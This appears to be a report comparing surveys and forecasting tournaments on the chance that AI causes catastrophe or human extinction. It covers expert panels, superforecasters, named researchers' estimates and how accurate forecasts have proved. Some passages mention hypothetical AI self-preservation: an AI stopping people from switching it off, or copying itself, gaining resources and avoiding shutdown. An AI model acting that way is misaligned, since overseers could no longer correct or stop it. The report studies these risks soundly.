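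Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether people learn the arguments before or after they become worried. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If learning the arguments makes people worry, the warnings should have increased concern. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and readers responded similarly to the different texts.

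This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Years of study might have a larger effect. But the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had four months to persuade one another and mostly failed.

Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor test of knowing the ideas. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the name for the argument. To find out whether knowledge or concern usually comes first, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, starting before those people had formed a view.

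### People who lead work on AI safety

The highest estimates in these surveys come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the "probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

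The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave at least 70%.

These figures are not a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general believe. The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that the risks deserve attention. Someone who studied the arguments and put the chance at one in a million would probably have moved on to other work, and so would be unlikely to be invited. The same selection affects views on timing, since people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to work on its dangers now.

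The survey does not represent everyone in AI safety either. One critic guessed that the people invited reflected about 30% of the thinking in the field. Others named groups with different views, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers.

None of this shows that the attendees are wrong. Nearly all of them are both knowledgeable and concerned, and as in Field's survey, nobody can tell whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

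Part of the 25% also covers outcomes other than extinction. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

The attendees' priorities did not depend only on how likely they thought each danger was. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power. Some said they had chosen problems they thought others were neglecting. If even people this worried can rank a danger lower because others are already working on it, the UCL respondents' choice of other worries is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

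### Catastrophes that cost $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues obtained some of the most alarming results from a large panel. Their Delphi study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% completed all three.

To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Another 109 participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each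 risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new safeguards |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% |
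| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The panel rated these five risks the most severe overall. With practical safeguards, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, including environmental harm and inequality. All 24 risks remained at 5% or more.

The results look less strange given that a financial loss of more than $100 billion can qualify as a catastrophe under the study's definition. A severe hurricane can cost that much. An expert could therefore expect false information to cause a catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

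Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion during testing, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap in the scale. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between a level that was too low and one that was too high.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. This wording makes the experts' beliefs sound like a measured property of the risks. The summary also defines catastrophe, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily imagine something close to extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%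 by 2030.

Combining the 18 results as if they were separate dangers would also be a mistake. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap: one AI-assisted cyberattack could count as a weapons risk, a dangerous capability and a result of competition between developers. If they overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

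The averages in these surveys also hide sharp disagreement among experts about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, especially from risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

### Probabilities from named researchers

News reports often quote individuals instead of citing surveys. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects many of these statements. The table adds Yann LeCun's estimate, which Field cites, and two from Axios. The estimate from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy appears in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and the one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, appears in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

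| Person | Year | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2023 | Below 1% | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Shane Legg | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI |
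| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly harms its future in the same period |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Over 50% | The "existential threat" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | Over 80% | P(doom), not defined further |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported 2026 | 99.99% | P(doom), not defined further |

The table shows how widely informed people can disagree. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the same technology. An average would not be meaningful, because nobody chose these people to represent the field. Everyone quoted in the online companion had signed the 2023 open letter on extinction risk, so it leaves out researchers who refused to sign. Journalists also have a reason to quote extreme figures such as 99.99%, because they attract attention.

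The estimates also refer to different outcomes. Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI systems with human feedback, put the probability of irreversible harm at more than twice that of most people dying. Both estimates cover the first 10 years after AI makes human labour obsolete, rather than a fixed calendar period.

Individuals also change their minds. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his estimate had been about 20% two years earlier. Hinton's personal estimate in 2024 was above 50%, but Axios reports a more recent one of 10% to 20% and quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Christiano sounded more worried about the near future in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

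The online companion also questions the use of P(doom). One person may give a high figure because catastrophe seems impossible to prevent, and another because people could prevent it but probably won't. They would give the same number but disagree about whether there is any point in trying. Asking each of them for the probability of catastrophe under each possible government response would reveal the difference.

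## The same people asked about several risks

A survey of AI researchers gives no figure for nuclear war, and a survey of nuclear specialists may use a different definition of disaster. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking one group about several risks, with the same definitions and deadline. The two main studies of this kind are a forecasting tournament in 2022 and a panel survey in 2026.

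### Two earlier attempts

In July 2008, participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk filled in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median guesses of the probability of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, each at three levels of severity. The table leaves out nanotechnology accidents and nuclear terrorism, which had low medians for extinction.

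| Danger before 2100 | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The ranking of the risks depends on the death toll. AI ranked second from last of the eight as a cause of a million deaths, but joint first as a cause of extinction. The median estimate for a natural pandemic falls from 60% for a million deaths to 0.05% for extinction. The median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, presumably because many respondents thought that a machine able to kill a billion people could kill everyone.

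The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the respondents had all chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. The questionnaire had no item on climate change, although several people wrote it in. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for the highest estimate, but they were not among the main risks in the 2022 tournament.

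Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one person's judgements, but he also used a single definition for every risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and one in 10,000 from natural pandemics. By his estimates, AI is about 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause such a catastrophe.

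### How the tournament worked

Ord's book was one reason for the 2022 tournament. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, who helped run the tournament. He said that many people cited Ord's table, though it held the forecasts of one person with limited knowledge of some of the fields. Karger and a colleague looked for a systematic survey of many experts on all these dangers but could not find one.

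The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In a post on the biological risks, Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In a companion post on AI, Hadshar swaps these numbers but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

The institute found experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 were AI experts, 14 specialised in biological risk, and Karger remembers around 10 nuclear specialists. The experts' experience varied widely, and eight of the 14 biological specialists were graduate students.

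Both groups may be unrepresentative. Karger said three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the dangers were too small to be worth forecasting. Some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

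The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the forecasts of other teams and had a last chance to revise its own.

Everyone had to forecast the main risks and was also given a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers had spent about six months on the definitions, and the one for an existential catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and teammates voted on whose comments were most useful. The winners received cash prizes.

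Paying people for accurate forecasts is harder when the deadline is 2100. Even in 2100, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the result would barely show who had forecast better. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, a forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance will have given survival 97%, and one who gave extinction 0.38% will have given survival 99.62%.

For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Their scores were higher the closer these predictions were to the actual answers. The method assumes that people who understand a question well are also good at predicting what other careful people will conclude.

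People with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower figure, because the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well.

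Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. These overestimates would lower their scores even if they were right about the danger.

### What they forecast

The superforecasters' medians allow the tournament's most direct comparison because the same group assessed every risk. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

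| Superforecasters' median, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural hazards, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought a catastrophe was to leave almost no survivors, which is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI differs from the other dangers because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

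The gap between the risks also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was 0.5%, 50 times their figure for AI. They expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2030, and their nuclear figure for 2100 was only about twice the one for AI.

The experts' figures are less consistent to compare, because the estimate for each danger came from specialists in that field. About 30 people gave the AI figure and seven gave the pathogen figure, and the two groups may not have agreed about each other's subjects.

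| Extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Other natural hazards | 0.004% | 0.0043% | About 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was 12%, compared with 2.13% for superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median was 20%, compared with 9.05% for superforecasters. According to the institute's announcement, the two groups were furthest apart on AI. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was much larger for extinction from pathogens.

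The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the others. The institute's funders worried that a long discussion of how to kill people with a disease might produce dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about pathogen catastrophes and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament. Participants did not explain or debate their answers. The figures in the table come from the second survey, which only seven of the 14 biological specialists who completed the first survey also completed.

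The main tournament included a less extreme question about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Several teams noted that the historical record implied a chance of about 20% to 24% of a natural pandemic on that scale by 2100. Experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%, on the grounds that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance have made such a disaster less likely than in the past. The superforecasters' median fell from 4% to 1% for a natural pathogen that kills 10% of humanity, and to 0.0018% for one that causes extinction.

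These gaps can change the answers to practical questions. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's forecasts to examine whether scientific progress is worth the dangers it creates. Rodriguez said in the interview with Karger that Clancy's results depended greatly on which group's forecasts he used. In such cases, Karger advises trying both sets of figures and being less confident in any conclusion that holds for only one.

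Generalist forecasters also disagree among themselves. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk. By mid-2023, Metaculus's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause had risen to 38%, and its estimate for one caused by AI from 6% to 15%.

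### No figure for climate catastrophe

The tournament had no question on whether climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. Williams lists the man-made dangers it covered as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Readers can easily miss this omission because the institute has described the tournament as covering threats "including risks from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war, and pandemics", and Karger gave a similar list in the interview.

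The climate questions covered topics such as global temperature, the cost of making hydrogen with renewable electricity, and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts of warming but did not estimate how many people it might kill.

A climate disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would count towards the total for any cause. Superforecasters' median for any cause was 9.05%, and their medians for the listed dangers add up to about 8%, which leaves about one percentage point for climate change and all other unlisted causes. This is only a rough guide to what they thought about climate, because medians from separate questions need not add up. The same subtraction for extinction leaves more than half of the 1% total unexplained.

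### Why they disagreed about AI

Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to become very capable. The organisers defined an advanced AI system with a long list of abilities, and the median date for its arrival was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed far more about AI's effects on the economy. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

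According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments about catastrophe, sceptics thought killing most of humanity would be extremely difficult in practice. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples. Either group alone would exceed the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors, and an AI would have little reason to spend resources finding them. Sceptics also expected people to fight back and governments to keep AI away from critical systems.

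More worried participants replied that people would hand control to AI because it would be so much more efficient. They thought an AI might stop people from switching it off so that it could keep pursuing its goal, or might, as a side effect, destroy something humans need, for example by lowering oxygen in the air to stop metal from corroding. They also argued that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, so today's practical obstacles would be a poor guide to what it could do.

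Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of the disagreement. When participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' 1%.

Timing accounts for some of the rest. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%. A smaller study by the institute found a similar pattern among 22 people, divided into a worried group that put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and a sceptical group that put it at about 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100, because the wider set included the deaths of half of humanity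 together with a large fall in wellbeing. Even so, many of the sceptics evidently thought the danger was real but distant.

### People who worry about everything

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. This may be because, as Karger suggests, some people see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient, whatever the danger. People may also use numbers differently, so that one person writes 5% where another with the same doubt would write 0.1%. Or they may think the dangers are connected, for instance because AI could help someone make a pathogen.

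The experts and the superforecasters gave almost the same estimate for asteroids and other natural hazards, where both groups could consult a long record of past events. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for risks with little or no such record.

The correlation means that a person's estimate of AI risk partly reflects how dangerous they think the world is in general, so the ratio between two of their answers is more informative than either answer alone. For example, someone who puts AI at 1% and all dangers together at 3% attributes a third of the danger to AI, as does someone who answers 20% and 60%.

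The two groups' spending priorities were also closer than their probabilities. When the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters considered AI neglected, so an extra dollar would do more good there even if nuclear war deserved more money overall.

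The tournament's participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute called back a few of them in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their original forecasts. The participants' accuracy on short-term questions has so far not shown whose view of the long-term risks is right.

### The 2026 panel

The best recent comparison comes from the ninth survey, or wave, of LEAP, the institute's standing panel on AI. The panel has more people than the tournament did, and a different mix of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

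In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI and a catastrophe from any cause, using the tournament's definition of catastrophe. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%.

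The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. The table compares the 67% figure with shares from the earlier studies. In every row except the last, the share is one group estimate divided by another, which is less reliable than calculating the share for each person.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Any cause | AI's share |
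|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 9.05% | 24% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 15% | 67% |

The last three rows use the same definition of catastrophe. Subtracting the AI risk from the total leaves about 7% for the superforecasters, 8% for the tournament's experts and 5% for the panel. In the slow scenario, AI's 2% risk would be 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. These are rough calculations, but they suggest that forecasters disagree much less about the combined risk from everything else than about AI, where estimates range from 2% to 12%.

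Some catastrophes could be counted under more than one risk. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, one forecaster might call it an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic. In their written reasons, LEAP's experts disagreed about how much to attribute to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers would remain serious with or without AI, and attributed a smaller share to it.

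Panellists at both ends of the range agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some still thought deaths on this scale were unlikely, because smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules first.

The 10% forecast is conditional on rapid progress, so an overall estimate would also need the chance that progress will be rapid. The panel's first report originally gave that chance as 23%, but the figure is a forecast of the share of panellists who will vote for "rapid". In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the two can differ. A panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. The best forecast of the share is then (0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%), or about 36%.

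titotal also suspects that many panellists misread the long question, and one superforecaster admitted having done so. The institute defended asking about the panel's future votes, because it can check those forecasts in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings. The error does not touch the Wave 9 figures, but multiplying them by 23% would repeat it.

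Wave 9 also shows how much the threshold affects the estimate. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which is at least 12 times the figure for an AI catastrophe by the same date. Experts most often expected the smaller event to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Either could easily cost $100 billion without killing anywhere near 800 million people.

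Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, higher than experts did, while the general public gave it 35%. In the tournament, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The two sets of answers come from different people in different years, but they suggest that superforecasters give low estimates of catastrophe more because they doubt extreme outcomes than because they are generally confident that AI will be safe.

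## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome yet, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. They have brought worried and unworried forecasters together to see whether argument would change either side's views, and compared short-range forecasts with what happened. Some critics think such exercises are misguided because a probability of human extinction has no sound basis.

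### Eight weeks of argument

In July 2023 Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants in the 2022 tournament had never seriously encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while discussing a dozen other questions. A follow-up study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023 bears on this explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

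The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the study can only show whether people with these views can persuade each other, not how common either view is.

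Both groups had a fair chance to consider each other's arguments. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from the AI company DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

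The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than the wording in the AI Impacts survey, covering only extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. It excluded outcomes in which people live comfortably but have no say in humanity's future.

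| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. Forecasts moved little, and the debate may not have been the cause. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

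The larger tournament produced slightly more convergence. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that before any discussion, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median only fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because news about AI could also have caused it.

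Stalemates like this also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars who had taken part in such projects answered when asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Unlike the AI forecasters, who had only arguments to consider, some of these scholars had new results from a joint study.

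### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement, including that the participants had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this explanation, since both groups could summarise the opposing case well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right and some of them seem unlikely.

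Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would have settled the argument. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might settle it by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

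The answer to that question should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. Karger told Rodriguez that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. Without such a finding, the concerned group would become somewhat less worried.

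The two groups also differed on which developments would change their forecasts. Progress in alignment research would matter most to the concerned group, along with a year-long war between major powers, which might set off a race to build AI. The sceptics' forecasts depended more on whether lethal new technologies appeared or AI systems sought power in practice. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to be treating a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than to be following the crowd.

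Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement between the two groups. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

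This helps to explain why the two groups nearly agree about the next 1,000 years, with estimates of 40% and 30% that AI will cause extinction, halve the human population or push average wellbeing below four out of ten. Much of their disagreement is about timing, but some is about severity, since two people can give the same total probability to a list of disasters while expecting different ones. The difficulty of killing the last survivors doesn't fully explain the sceptics' doubts about this century, because they also gave only a 1% chance that AI will kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, against the concerned group's 32%.

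The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the institute's announcement wondered whether they would trust such arguments on other subjects, or were making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it at length, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. This plausibly explains why the concerned group's arguments are longer, but long arguments about the future still have a poor record.

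Karger thinks the evidence favours the explanations based on differences in long-term expectations and worldview, which he calls the less hopeful result. If the two sides disagree mainly about the distant future, events before 2030 will provide little evidence about who is right.

### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

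| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It came in July 2025.

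Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

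Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat simple forecasts that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

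The no-change rule scored well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen. Anyone who applied the same rule to human extinction would be right every time the forecast could be checked, because nobody would be alive to check it after an extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust either the higher or the lower estimates more.

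Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted each other's answers, tended to give lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the people who best predicted others' forecasts plausibly also best understood their opponents' arguments. That may be true, but predicting other participants' answers is a different skill from predicting events, and the participants who predicted events best were no less worried than the rest.

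### Eighteen months of surprises

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against a year and a half of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well.

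Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

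The largest surprise was in research mathematics. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which Todd cites, the median respondent thought AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters do not always fall so far behind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of AI's 2025 score on FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Forecasts of scores on two tests of software and computer skills were fairly close. The only large error was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd attributes some of the earlier errors to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024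 would last. By the end of 2025 it clearly had, and Todd's forecasts became more accurate.

### Faster progress and greater danger

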